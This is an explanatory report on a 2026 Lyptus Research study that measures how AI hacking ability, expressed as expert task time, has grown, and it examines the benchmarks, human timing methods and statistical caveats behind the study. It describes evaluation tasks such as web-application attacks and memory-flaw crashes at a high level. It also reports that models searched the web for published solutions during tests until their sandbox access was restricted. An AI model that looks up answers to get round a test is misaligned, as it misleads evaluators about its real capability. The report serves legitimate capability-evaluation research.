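# The Lyptus Research study of AI hacking ability and its 5.7-month doubling time

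## What the study measured and what it found

*Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons* is a study of how well AI models can hack. Lyptus Research, a small AI safety group in Sydney, published it in April 2026. The researchers gave hacking tasks to models from 2019 through early 2026 and measured each model's ability by how long a human expert would need for the kind of task that the model completes in 50% of attempts. By this measure, the ability of the best models has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024. The two strongest models in the study reached a little over three hours.

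### Hacking tasks and the models that attempt them

Offensive cyber work means breaking into computer systems. Criminals and intelligence services do it, and so do professionals whom owners hire to find the weak points in their systems before anyone else does. Much of the work involves finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that weaken security, and building exploits, which are working methods of using those flaws. Building an exploit may take far longer than finding the vulnerability.

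To test a model's hacking skill without causing harm, researchers usually borrow a format from security competitions called a capture-the-flag task, or CTF. The solver breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden string, the flag. Scoring is easy to automate because a submitted string either matches the flag or does not. A benchmark is a fixed set of automatically scored tasks that researchers use to compare models. The Lyptus team used seven benchmarks, some made up of CTFs and some of other kinds of task.

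Language models process text in tokens, most of which are a little shorter than an English word. In a hacking task, a model reads the instructions, then issues commands and reads what the practice system returns until it finds the flag or reaches its token budget. The budget limits how much text the model may process in one attempt, including the instructions, the commands and the system's replies. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has pointed out that such budgets keep tests affordable and comparable. The Lyptus team allowed two million tokens for its main results, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

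Most frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given date, run only on their developers' computers, but anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it. The developer cannot take the model back or monitor how people use it, so how far open-weight models trail frontier models matters a good deal for hacking.

### Human time as a yardstick

The study's unit of measurement comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI models can do. In March 2025, METR researchers tackled a long-standing problem with benchmarks. Benchmarks become saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the benchmark to separate them, and researchers have to build a harder one. Scores on the new benchmark have no obvious relation to scores on the old one, so there was no good way to put GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, on the same scale as a model from 2025.

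Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed using the time a task takes a person as the common scale. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and paid skilled people to do most of them, recording how long they took. The shortest took about a second and the longest 30 hours. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples alone, takes 56 minutes. Making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster takes about eight hours.

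The researchers then gave the same tasks to the models. Success rates fell as human time rose, smoothly enough to fit a curve that gives a model's chance of success for each human time. A model's time horizon is the human time at which this success curve passes through 50%. The curve also gives horizons for other probabilities, and METR publishes one for 80%, but a time horizon without a stated percentage means the 50% figure. On METR's software tasks, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

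METR keeps its current figures on a page called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it advises readers to think of the person whose time is used as a new hire or freelance contractor who has the skills but has never seen the project. Someone who knows the project well would often be much quicker.

Human time is also only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model. Models fail at some tasks that people do quickly, and they easily complete others that people find difficult. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* makes this point about hacking tasks in particular. The method only requires human time to track difficulty on average over many tasks, not for each one.

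### The researchers and their results

Sean Peters, who founded Lyptus, spent twelve years as a software engineer and team lead in research organisations before turning to AI safety. Peters had already made a trial run of METR's method on hacking tasks, described in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025). By November 2025 Jack Payne had joined the work, as Peters (2025) announced in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*. Payne, the first author of the 2026 study, built the software that runs the models through the tasks and managed the work with the human experts.

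Two grants totaling $73,000 paid for the study and for a separate project that the group later shelved. Both grants came through Joel Becker, a co-author of the 2025 METR paper whose method the study uses. In a comment on the group's later funding request, Becker praised the human time estimates as reasonable, which is "less common than you might think", but also guessed that the most recent models would saturate all of the tasks.

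Jack Clark quotes the study's main findings in the newsletter *Import AI 452* (6 April 2026). Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes one of the two leading models. The data set has 291 tasks, and ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate the time estimates. Clark lists fifteen models. Only three (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) date from before 2024. The other twelve range from Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o in 2024 to four models from early 2026.

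GPT-2 had the shortest time horizon, at 30 seconds. The longest were 3.1 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers describe as "roughly half a working day of professional offensive security work". The difference between those two, about 3%, is too small to read anything into. In a list of common misunderstandings of its own measurements, METR (2026) advised against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The increase from 30 seconds to 3.2 hours is a factor of 384, or between eight and nine doublings in about seven years.

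The time horizon grows about 2.3-fold in a year if it doubles every 9.8 months, and about 4.3-fold if it doubles every 5.7 months. Over two years the growth is roughly 5-fold or 18-fold, so a forecast depends heavily on which trend it assumes. GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 both lie above both fitted lines, which is some evidence for the faster trend or an even faster one. So is a further test in which GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers gave it ten million tokens instead of two million.

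The best recent open-weight model in the study was GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It lagged the leading closed models by 5.7 months. The doubling time since 2024 is also 5.7 months, but that is a separate figure, which measures how fast AI hacking ability grew.

### What "50% at 3.2 hours" means

AISI, which runs a similar measurement, has published a template for stating such results with all their conditions. Following that template, the Lyptus result is that in the study's testing setup, with two million tokens per task, Claude Opus 4.6 would succeed about half the time at hacking tasks that take human experts 3.2 hours, provided those tasks resemble the ones in the study. Headlines drop most of these conditions, but each one matters. Changing the token budget alone accounts for the jump from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

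Solving 3.2-hour tasks "half the time" could mean that the model always solves half of them and never solves the other half, or that it has an even chance on each one. Results on METR's software tasks fall between the two. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If hacking tasks behave similarly, giving Opus 4.6 a second and third try would help with some 3.2-hour tasks and do nothing for others.

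Opus 4.6 may also be unreliable on tasks shorter than 3.2 hours, because the chance of success rises only gradually as tasks get shorter. In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. If that ratio held for hacking, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon would be about 30 to 50 minutes. METR warns against assuming that a model can be given every task shorter than its horizon, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

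The 3.2-hour figure measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, and the model may finish faster. People who see the figure for the first time often misread it as how long the model can hack by itself.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not its speed, so a model whose horizon doubles may not have become any faster. METR says AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and have less to look up. The gap can be much wider. Digital Today reported on an AISI test in which GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, finished a reverse-engineering task (working out how a program functions without its source code) in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. AISI thought a human expert could spend about 12 hours on the same task, which would make the model about 70 times faster.

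The study measured performance on practice tasks and has no data on attacks, so "doubling every 5.7 months" does not describe growth in the number of attacks. Reading it that way is the mistake that matters most for policy. The number of real break-ins depends on who wants to commit them, what access they have and who is defending. Repeating a short task many times also does not lengthen a time horizon. METR, for example, counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A criminal could therefore do enormous harm with a model whose time horizon was short, by using it to break into a thousand poorly protected systems one after another. Peters also cautions in the group's funding request that people can overstate what current models can do in absolute terms, because a full attack on an organisation with even moderately good defenders is "a very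 different proposition" from an isolated benchmark task.

### Newer models, and the steps behind the number

Newer models have overtaken the study's two leaders, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day after Clark's newsletter appeared. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in a simulated corporate network attack of 32 linked steps, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Opus 4.6 an average of 16. OpenAI followed GPT-5.3 Codex with GPT-5.4 and then GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time in AISI's hardest set of CTFs, against 52.4% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Progress has continued since, and in December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive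 cyber capability demands a response*.

The figure of 3.2 hours is therefore a reading from early 2026. The doubling time has a better chance of outliving the models behind it, provided that the measurement is sound, and the measurement has five steps:

1. Choose the tasks. They have to run from very short to very long, or the weakest models will fail everything and the strongest will fail nothing.
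2. Find the human time of each task, by timing experts or asking them for estimates. If every human time were twice too long, every time horizon would be twice too long as well and the doubling time would not change. If only the long tasks had inflated times, the doubling time itself would come out too short.
3. Run each model on the tasks under a fixed token budget and record whether it succeeds or fails.
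4. Fit a success curve for each model and read off the human time at which the chance of success is 50%.
5. Plot the time horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit a trend, whose slope gives the doubling time.

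## Choosing the tasks, from a 2025 trial run to the set of 291

The tasks have to range from a few seconds to many hours of human time because researchers can only locate a model's horizon between the tasks it completes and the tasks it fails. If a model fails every task, its horizon could be just below the length of the shortest one or a thousand times lower. If it completes every task, the results set no upper limit on its horizon.

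Benchmarks rarely include very short tasks, because every current model would pass them. METR's largest set of software tasks starts at about one minute, which is far too long for GPT-2. Kwa and colleagues filled the gap with 66 single-step tasks of one to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files most likely contains a password. They wrote these tasks before running any model on them, to avoid biasing the results. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they still had few tasks between 30 seconds and about four minutes, which limits how well they can measure horizons in that range.

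Nobody breaks into a computer in two seconds, so the short tasks in the hacking studies are mostly single commands that security professionals type routinely.

### The trial of July 2025

Peters ran the trial alone, as a learning project, and paid for it personally. It combined five benchmarks with 552 tasks in all.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Human time | What the model must produce | Tool calls allowed |
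|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | A terminal command, or part of one | – |
| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | A terminal command | – |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | A flag | 15 |
| NYU CTF Bench | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | A flag | 25 |
| Cybench | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | A flag | 25 |

Peters wrote CyBashBench to cover the shortest tasks. Cybench was the only benchmark with human times from real competitions. It used first-blood times, which measure how long the first team took to solve a task. Peters estimated nearly all the other times, mostly with help from an AI model.

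Nine models attempted each task once. For the CTFs, a model worked inside a sandbox, a sealed-off practice machine, and failed if it did not submit the flag within 15 or 25 tool calls. A tool call is one use of a tool, typically to run a command. GPT-2 and GPT-3 can only continue a text, so Peters gave them worked examples to imitate in the terminal tasks and entered a zero for every CTF.

The best models had a time horizon of about six minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every five months since 2019. This trend is based on seven of the nine models, and an exponential curve fits their horizons closely (R² = 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit). But none of the seven was released between March 2022 and June 2024. Peters wanted to include GPT-4 and the early Claude and Gemini models, but their developers appeared to have withdrawn them from public use.

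Oddly, OpenAI's lightweight o4-mini had a slightly longer horizon than the company's larger o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters searched the logs, found no obvious grading errors, and thought chance was the most likely explanation. With one attempt per task and few tasks longer than ten minutes, a few lucky successes can change the order of the models. Peters does not discuss the fact that o4-mini also graded the two terminal benchmarks, including its own answers. This probably had little effect on its rank, since a model with a six-minute horizon should pass most of the very short tasks anyway.

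Peters listed five limitations:

- Most human times were AI-assisted estimates by a software engineer with no professional hacking experience.
- Many of the tasks had almost certainly been in the models' training data.
- The prompts and the caps on tool calls could have raised or lowered the scores.
- Each model had only one attempt per task.
- The AI grader could make mistakes.

Six minutes was also only about a tenth of the horizon METR had found for software tasks. Peters suggested that the first-blood times came from elite teams, which work much faster than the professionals METR hired, and that one wrong step can ruin an attack and give the attacker little idea why.

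The five-month doubling time has a further weakness at its early end. If the horizon was six minutes in June 2025 and had doubled every five months, the trend line would be at about 0.03 seconds when GPT-2 was released in November 2019. GPT-2's own result need not lie exactly on the line, but with a fit this close it is unlikely to be anywhere near a full second. The shortest tasks took a person about a second, so the trend seems to depend on extrapolating far below anything Peters measured. The 2026 study found a horizon of 30 seconds for GPT-2, roughly a thousand times longer, which probably explains most of the difference between five months and that study's 9.8 months.

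The two studies' figures for recent models also differ. An increase from six minutes in mid-2025 to 3.2 hours in early 2026 would be five doublings in well under a year, much faster than the trend in either study. Most of that increase must come from the changes in tasks, human times and budgets, so it would be a mistake to treat the two figures as points on one trend.

### The plan of November 2025

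When Payne joined the work, Peters published a plan for a better study. All of the trial's longer tasks were CTFs, which Peters called useful but only "a narrow slice of real offensive work". Peters planned to add CVE-Bench and CyberGym, two benchmarks made from vulnerabilities in real software. Each model would attempt each task three to five times to reduce the role of luck. A paid security expert would estimate the human times and reconcile them with first-blood times where those existed. Peters and Payne also intended to test more models, improve the prompts, and read more of the logs to make sure each model had a fair chance. As a stretch goal, they wanted to try models inside more elaborate software, such as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

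The finished study included both new benchmarks and used ten professionals, while the plan had mentioned one. Clark and The Decoder do not report how many attempts each model had at a task or whether the group reached the stretch goal.

### The seven benchmarks of 2026

The seven benchmarks as published contain well over 2,000 tasks, including 1,507 in CyberGym alone, so the study's 291 must be a selection. That is about half as many tasks as in the trial, spread over two more benchmarks. Neither Clark nor The Decoder gives the number of tasks from each benchmark. This matters because a set with 200 terminal commands and 91 long tasks would measure the latest models much less precisely than one with 91 terminal commands and 200 long tasks.

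The human times for each benchmark come from *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned, machine-written summary of the study. Its doubling times and horizons match those that Clark and The Decoder report, which is somewhat reassuring, but neither gives ranges that could confirm the human times.

| Benchmark | Human time in the 2026 study, according to the summary | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
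| CyBashBench | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes | Routine terminal commands |
| NL2Bash | 9.5 seconds to 18.3 minutes | Turning instructions into commands |
| InterCode-CTF | 4.5 to 41.3 minutes | Beginners' security puzzles |
| NYU CTF Bench | 35.4 minutes to 6.8 hours | University competition puzzles |
| Cybench | 37.4 minutes to 6.3 hours | Professional competition puzzles |
| CVE-Bench | 2.4 to 4.6 hours | Attacking web applications |
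| CyberGym | 2.8 to 6.5 hours | Triggering known flaws in large programs |

The summary also leaves unclear whether each range covers every task or excludes the extremes, as a range between two percentiles would. Cybench gives some reason to suspect percentiles, since its range in the summary is 37 minutes to 6.3 hours, while its first-blood times run from two minutes to almost 25 hours. But the researchers could also have narrowed the range by dropping tasks or by replacing the competition times with new estimates.

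In CyBashBench, the model has to write, complete or choose a command for a Linux terminal. Peters used six formats, from translating a whole instruction into a command to supplying one missing word, and included only things that security experts do so often that they barely have to think. In NL2Bash, every task is to translate plain English into a command. It is less specific to security, but it adds variety because other people wrote it and some of its commands are more complicated. Because different commands can do the same job, the trial needed an AI grader to judge whether an answer was equivalent to the correct one. Both benchmarks test skills that attackers use constantly, but neither requires the model to carry out an attack.

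**Competition puzzles.** The InterCode-CTF tasks come from picoCTF, an online platform that teaches security to high-school students. In one, the solver recovers a message because the sender used the same encryption key twice. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) collects 200 harder tasks from a competition that New York University runs every year. The largest groups are 52 tasks on breaking encryption, 51 on reverse engineering, and 39 on exploiting flaws in compiled programs. The rest cover digital forensics, websites and miscellaneous skills. According to Peters, many of the NYU tasks are difficult even for experts.

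*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) has the most demanding puzzles. Its 40 tasks come from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024, and some involve vulnerabilities from real software. Without hints, none of the eight models tested solved any task that had taken the first human team to solve it more than 11 minutes, but most attempts at the other tasks succeeded. This is good evidence, at least within one benchmark, for the Lyptus study's basic assumption that tasks that take humans longer are also harder for models.

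In all three CTF benchmarks, the solver knows there is a weakness to find because someone has planted it, but there is no such guarantee with a real system.

**Attacks on web applications.** *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 vulnerabilities from the US government's public database, all rated critical and published within six weeks of each other in 2024. Each affects a free web application, such as an online shop or an add-on for the website builder WordPress. The model attacks a working copy of the application and succeeds if it achieves any one of eight goals, which include reading private files, altering the database, logging in as the administrator and making the site stop responding. A program installed alongside the application checks for all eight goals.

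The benchmark has two settings. In one, the model receives a short description of the vulnerability, much as an attacker might learn of it from a public warning before the software's owner has installed the update. In the other, the model has to find the vulnerability unaided. Clark and The Decoder do not report which setting the Lyptus team used, although the same task could take an expert much longer without the description. Zhu and colleagues spent between five and 24 hours on each vulnerability, which is more than the 2.4 to 4.6 hours in the summary but includes installing the vulnerable application as well as attacking it.

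**Flaws in large programs.** *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 widely used open-source projects. All are memory-safety flaws, which means the program can be made to read or write memory it shouldn't. The model receives the source code, typically hundreds of thousands of lines, and a short description of the flaw, and must write an input that crashes the program. The crash counts only if the same input doesn't crash the repaired version, which shows that the model triggered the right flaw. Earlier research cited in the paper found that experts take about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report, which is within the summary's range of 2.8 to 6.5 hours.

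CyberGym tests an intermediate step of an attack. The model starts with a description of roughly where the flaw is. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws with a description and 3.5% without one. A model that crashes the program still has much to do before it has an exploit that takes control of it. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on hacking agents that revise their own software, classes CyberGym as "white-box" because the model can read the code, and CVE-Bench as "black-box" because the model can only probe a running service from outside.

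In this collection, the type of task varies with its length. Nearly all the tasks under five minutes are terminal commands, while everything over an hour is a hard puzzle or a real vulnerability. GPT-2's horizon of 30 seconds therefore mostly measures how well it writes commands, while Opus 4.6's horizon of 3.2 hours mostly measures how well it handles hard puzzles and real vulnerabilities. If commands are easier for models than other tasks of the same length, the old models' horizons are overestimated, and so is the doubling time since 2019. This problem affects the 5.7-month figure less because that figure compares only models released since 2024.

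METR has the same difficulty with software, where success rates jump between the single-step tasks and the longer ones. Kwa and colleagues checked whether this distorted their trend by leaving out the single-step tasks. The resulting trend for 2023 to 2025 agreed with the trend since 2019.

### Solutions in the training data

Most of these tasks have been public for years, and competitors often publish explanations of how they solved them. A model trained on such an explanation can produce the flag without the skill the task is meant to test, a problem researchers call contamination. In the trial write-up, Peters cites analyses in which contamination raised accuracy by up to 14 percentage points on some tasks and had no noticeable effect on others.

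A model can also look up the answer during the test. Peters several times caught models searching the web for published solutions, and stopped them by restricting the sandbox's internet access.

The creators of the benchmarks tried to limit contamination, but their precautions become less effective as newer models are released. Zhang and colleagues chose recent competitions for Cybench, so nearly half of the tasks were newer than the training data of all but one of the models they tested. Developers of 2026 models will almost certainly have used text from after 2024, so the tasks are no longer new enough to prevent contamination. If newer models have seen more of the solutions, contamination lengthens the latest horizons most and makes the doubling time look shorter than it is.

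Wang and colleagues tested for contamination by comparing each of four models' success on vulnerabilities published before the end of its training data with its success on later ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the older vulnerabilities and 12.5% of the newer ones. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the older ones and 5.6% of the newer ones, but the difference could have been chance. The test makes a large effect unlikely for CyberGym, but it can't exclude a moderate one, because the newer group contained only about 90 to 140 vulnerabilities per model and each model reproduced between four and 11 of them. The result also doesn't apply to the CTF benchmarks, where a published solution may contain the flag itself.

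The Lyptus group has published its data on GitHub and Hugging Face. This lets other researchers check the work, but it also makes the tasks less reliable for measuring future models, because AI developers may train on them, by accident or on purpose. METR keeps most of its longer tasks private to prevent this.

### Broken tasks

A task that nobody can complete counts as a failure for every model. If many of the long tasks are broken, the best models' scores drop the most, because only they would otherwise have succeeded.

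Security tasks break easily because they often depend on a particular old version of a program, or on a server that has since shut down. Shao and colleagues started with 568 competition tasks and kept the 200 they confirmed were working. Zhang and colleagues wrote a program for each Cybench task that solves it automatically, so that anyone can check that the task can still be solved. Peters still found "entirely unsolvable" tasks in the existing benchmarks, and spent most of the trial's working time finding and fixing faults, many of them in the trial's own test software.

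CyberGym has less obvious defects. In its review of the evidence on Anthropic's Mythos models, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the benchmark's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. The instructions also don't make clear that only the described flaw counts, so a model may score nothing for finding a different way to crash the program if it also crashes the repaired version.

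Wang and colleagues collected 759 crashes of this kind from their own tests. When they ran the same inputs on the latest versions of the programs, 35 still caused a crash, because of nine previously unreported vulnerabilities. The benchmark had scored these discoveries as failures, which would make a study of hacking ability understate what the models can do.

### Too few long tasks

Long tasks are expensive to build and to time, so every study of this kind has too few of them. In the trial, only NYU CTF Bench and Cybench had tasks longer than ten minutes, and those two benchmarks supplied just 90 of the 552 tasks. The two benchmarks added since then have improved the coverage of long tasks. According to the summary's ranges, four of the seven benchmarks now include tasks both shorter and longer than 3.2 hours, so the horizons of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at the standard token budget lie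 well inside the data.

GPT-5.3 Codex's figure of 10.5 hours, reached with a larger token budget, is an extrapolation if the longest task takes 6.8 hours. The researchers fitted a success curve to shorter tasks, and the curve was still above 50% where the data ended. It would fall to 50% at 10.5 hours if it kept the same shape.

By a rough calculation, only about two tasks may separate a horizon of 10.5 hours from one of 6.8 hours. If the success curve is as steep as on METR's software tasks, where the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, a model with a 10.5-hour horizon would complete about 59% of tasks that take a person 6.8 hours, while a model with a 6.8-hour horizon would complete 50%. If the study had 20 tasks of that length, the difference would be about two tasks. The larger budget clearly helped GPT-5.3 Codex, but 10.5 hours is better read as "longer than the study could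 measure" than as a precise result.

If the summary's ranges leave out the extremes, the set may contain a few tasks longer than 10.5 hours, possibly including Cybench's 25-hour one. So few tasks would still be weak evidence for the far end of a curve. AISI has run into the same limit with its own tests, whose longest task takes 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded so often on the longest tasks that AISI could not put a firm upper bound on their time horizons.

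Several of the benchmarks are now saturated or close to it:

- **Cybench** is saturated. Claude Opus 4.5 already solved about 82% of a subset at the first attempt in November 2025, and Epoch AI judged in June 2026 that Mythos Preview had essentially reached the top.
- **CyberGym** is also saturated in Epoch AI's judgement. The best result in the original paper was 22%, from GPT-5, and Opus 4.6 later reached 74%. Mythos Preview scored higher still, and the faulty descriptions make a score near 100% impossible.
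- **CVE-Bench** was close by late 2025. Peters reports 80% for GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November, against 40% for GPT-5 in August. The best result in the original paper was 13%, even with a description of the vulnerability and five attempts.
- **NYU CTF Bench** still had some room then. OpenAI uses a filtered set of its hardest tasks, on which GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 76%, though OpenAI counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds.

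Saturation of the three easier benchmarks does no harm, since their purpose is to place the older models. But Cybench and CyberGym supply many of the tasks that take more than three hours, and only tasks that long can distinguish between the strongest models. Researchers who want to extend the trend beyond Mythos Preview will need longer tasks and estimates of how long those take a human expert.

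## Timing the human experts

A task's human time depends on who does the task, when the clock starts, and how researchers treat people who give up. Researchers can time people doing the task or ask experts for an estimate. For competition puzzles, they can also use the competition's records of the first solve ("first blood") or a typical participant's time. These methods can give very different times for the same task, which affects the time horizons calculated from them.

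### Timed attempts and expert estimates

For METR's 2025 study of software tasks, Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, from professionals with about five years' experience on average. They set each task's human time to the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which one very slow person raises less than an ordinary average. For two attempts, the geometric mean is the square root of their product, so one hour and four hours average to two hours instead of two and a half.

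METR later enlarged the set to 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically made about four attempts at each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR used an expert's estimate because it had no timings or judged them invalid, for example when too few people had succeeded. In the original set, it had estimated the times for only 21 of 169 tasks, or 12%. Tasks that few people finish are mostly hard, so estimates tend to replace measurements for longer tasks.

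Leaving out failed attempts probably also biases the measured times downward. In the 2025 data, 236 of 249 attempts at the single-step tasks succeeded, but only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones did. Suppose one person finishes a task in four hours and another gives up after six. The recorded time is four hours, although the second person would have needed more than six. This hardly affects the single-step tasks, but it could make the longer ones look much quicker than they are.

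Estimates take much less work than timings because nobody has to finish the task, and most studies need some. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also uses a mixture of timed and estimated tasks. But experts may misjudge short and long tasks differently, as AI models do when they make the estimates. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how long an expert would need for various tasks. On Cybench, the set of professional competition puzzles, the models ranked the tasks roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times. On a set of software repairs, their estimates were too close together, so they separated the long tasks poorly.

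### How much the choice of human matters

People who can all complete a task still vary a lot in how long they take. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), beginners took an average of 3.0 hours to solve one puzzle, and experts took about 37 minutes. The samples were small, but a fivefold difference between beginners and experts is not surprising.

Familiarity with a project can affect how long a task takes as much as skill does. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict, but were lower than the maintainers' times would suggest. This is a reason to time skilled outsiders, since a model also starts without experience of the project.

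First-blood times come from the fastest teams, which are often groups of very experienced players working on the puzzle together. The times also depend on the size of the competition, because the fastest of 8,000 teams will usually beat the fastest of 100.

*GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports solve times for a cryptography puzzle that 32 of 368 teams solved. The fastest team took 25 minutes, the median was 5 hours 52 minutes, and the mean was 8 hours 6 minutes. A researcher could therefore record the same puzzle as a 25-minute task or a six-hour one. A typical solver probably worked for somewhere between those two times, because the clock started when the organisers published the puzzle and kept running while teams slept or worked on something else.

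Readers of the 2025 trial raised this objection to its Cybench times, and Peters agreed that it could help explain the short horizons. The first-blood times were also the main reference points for estimating how long the other competition puzzles would take, so any error in them would have affected nearly all of the trial's longer tasks.

One later result counts against the objection. Liu and colleagues estimated how hard each task is for AI from which models succeeded at it. They then converted this difficulty into human time using METR's software tasks, whose human times they already had. For Cybench, 92.3% of the predicted times were within a factor of two of the first-blood times. If the winning teams were ten times as fast as METR's professionals, the predictions should have been around ten times longer than the first-blood times.

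That is less decisive than it looks, for two reasons. Liu and colleagues left out every Cybench task that no model had solved, which are the ones most likely to have long predicted times. Models may also find competition puzzles easier than software tasks that take humans the same time, perhaps because the web is full of published solutions. This advantage would lengthen the measured horizons while the winners' speed shortens them, so the two effects could cancel out. The result does suggest that first-blood times need not give misleadingly short horizons, even if they are poor estimates of how long a working professional would take.

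### A competition with 8,129 human teams

Palisade Research, a group that studies AI hacking, got its human times from a far larger crowd. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two competitions in March 2025 that AI teams entered alongside people. The AI teams solved almost everything in the smaller one, so it could not measure the limit of their ability. The larger one, Cyber Apocalypse, ran from 21 to 26 March and had 62 challenges. A total of 8,129 human teams registered, with 18,369 players, and roughly half of the teams solved at least one challenge. The best AI agent solved 20 and finished 859th.

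The competition platform, Hack The Box, times each participant from when they first download the files or start the practice machine until they submit the flag. This is fairer than counting from publication, though the measured time still includes any breaks. Using these times and METR's method, Petrov and Volkov found a horizon of about one hour of effort for a median participant.

It is not entirely clear which humans the figure refers to. The text refers to a median participant, but the plot's caption refers to the top 1% of human teams. Petrov and Volkov also tried different cut-offs for who counts as an expert, and the horizon stayed within the same order of magnitude, though it could still have changed by a factor of several.

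An hour is about ten times the horizon in Peters's trial a few months later. The choice of human could explain much of the gap, but not necessarily all of it. The challenges were also different, and the team behind the best agent at Cyber Apocalypse had spent about 500 hours developing its software, while Peters used a simple setup with a tight limit on tool calls.

### What the ten professionals did

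Lyptus Research sought security professionals for the 2026 study through a recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*. The notice offered up to $100 an hour, or people could volunteer. It asked for at least 6 to 12 hours of work, or more than 30 from people whose skills were a strong match. The group would match tasks to each person's skills, which ranged from exploiting compiled programs to breaking encryption. An AI wrote the notice, so its details may not be exact.

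Clark reports that the data set includes completion transcripts and that the ten professionals "calibrated" its time estimates, which suggests that their work was used to check or adjust a larger body of estimates. But Clark, The Decoder and Peters do not report how many of the 291 tasks the professionals completed, how many they only estimated, or how the researchers reconciled completions and estimates. The November 2025 plan does not answer these questions, because Peters then expected to use a single expert.

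The budget gives a rough idea of how many hours of expert work the study could time. In a comment on the grant page *Evaluating model attack selection and offensive cyber horizons*, Peters puts the payments to expert participants at about $10,000, which would cover 100 hours at the top rate of $100 an hour, or 200 hours at $50. Volunteers may have added more. Ten people each doing the minimum of 6 to 12 hours would total 60 to 120 hours.

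A hundred hours is an average of about 21 minutes for each of the 291 tasks. According to the anonymous summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the tasks in CVE-Bench and CyberGym, the two benchmarks built from real vulnerabilities, take at least 2.4 hours each. Even if the professionals had worked only on these tasks and completed each one on the first attempt, 100 hours would have covered about 40 of them. So the human times for most of the long tasks are very probably estimates. METR had 2,529 hours of attempts, about 25 times as many, for a smaller set of tasks.

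Cybench's longest first-blood time in the competitions was about 750 times its shortest, but in the summary the longest task took only ten times as long as the shortest. If both ranges cover all 40 tasks, the researchers must have raised the shortest times and lowered the longest. Both changes would be reasonable, since ordinary professionals are slower than winning teams, and a first-blood time of 25 hours may include a night's sleep. But experts who avoid extreme guesses would produce the same pattern.

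### How timing errors change the trend

Whether such errors affect the doubling time depends on whether they are the same for short and long tasks. Suppose the true time horizon of the best models starts at H₀ and doubles every d months. After t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

Now suppose that the recorded human time R of a task is related to its true human time T by

R = c × T^g,

where c and g are constants. A model that succeeds half the time at tasks of true length H will succeed half the time at tasks of recorded length c × H^g. Its recorded horizon after t months is therefore

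c × H₀^g × 2^(gt/d),

which doubles every d/g months. The constant c does not affect the doubling time at all.

If g = 1, every time is wrong by the same factor. This would happen if elite players were used for every task and were always, say, five times as fast as ordinary professionals. The doubling time would still be right, but forecasts of when models will reach a particular horizon would be off. With a doubling time of 5.7 months, a twofold error shifts the forecast date by 5.7 months, and a tenfold error by about 19.

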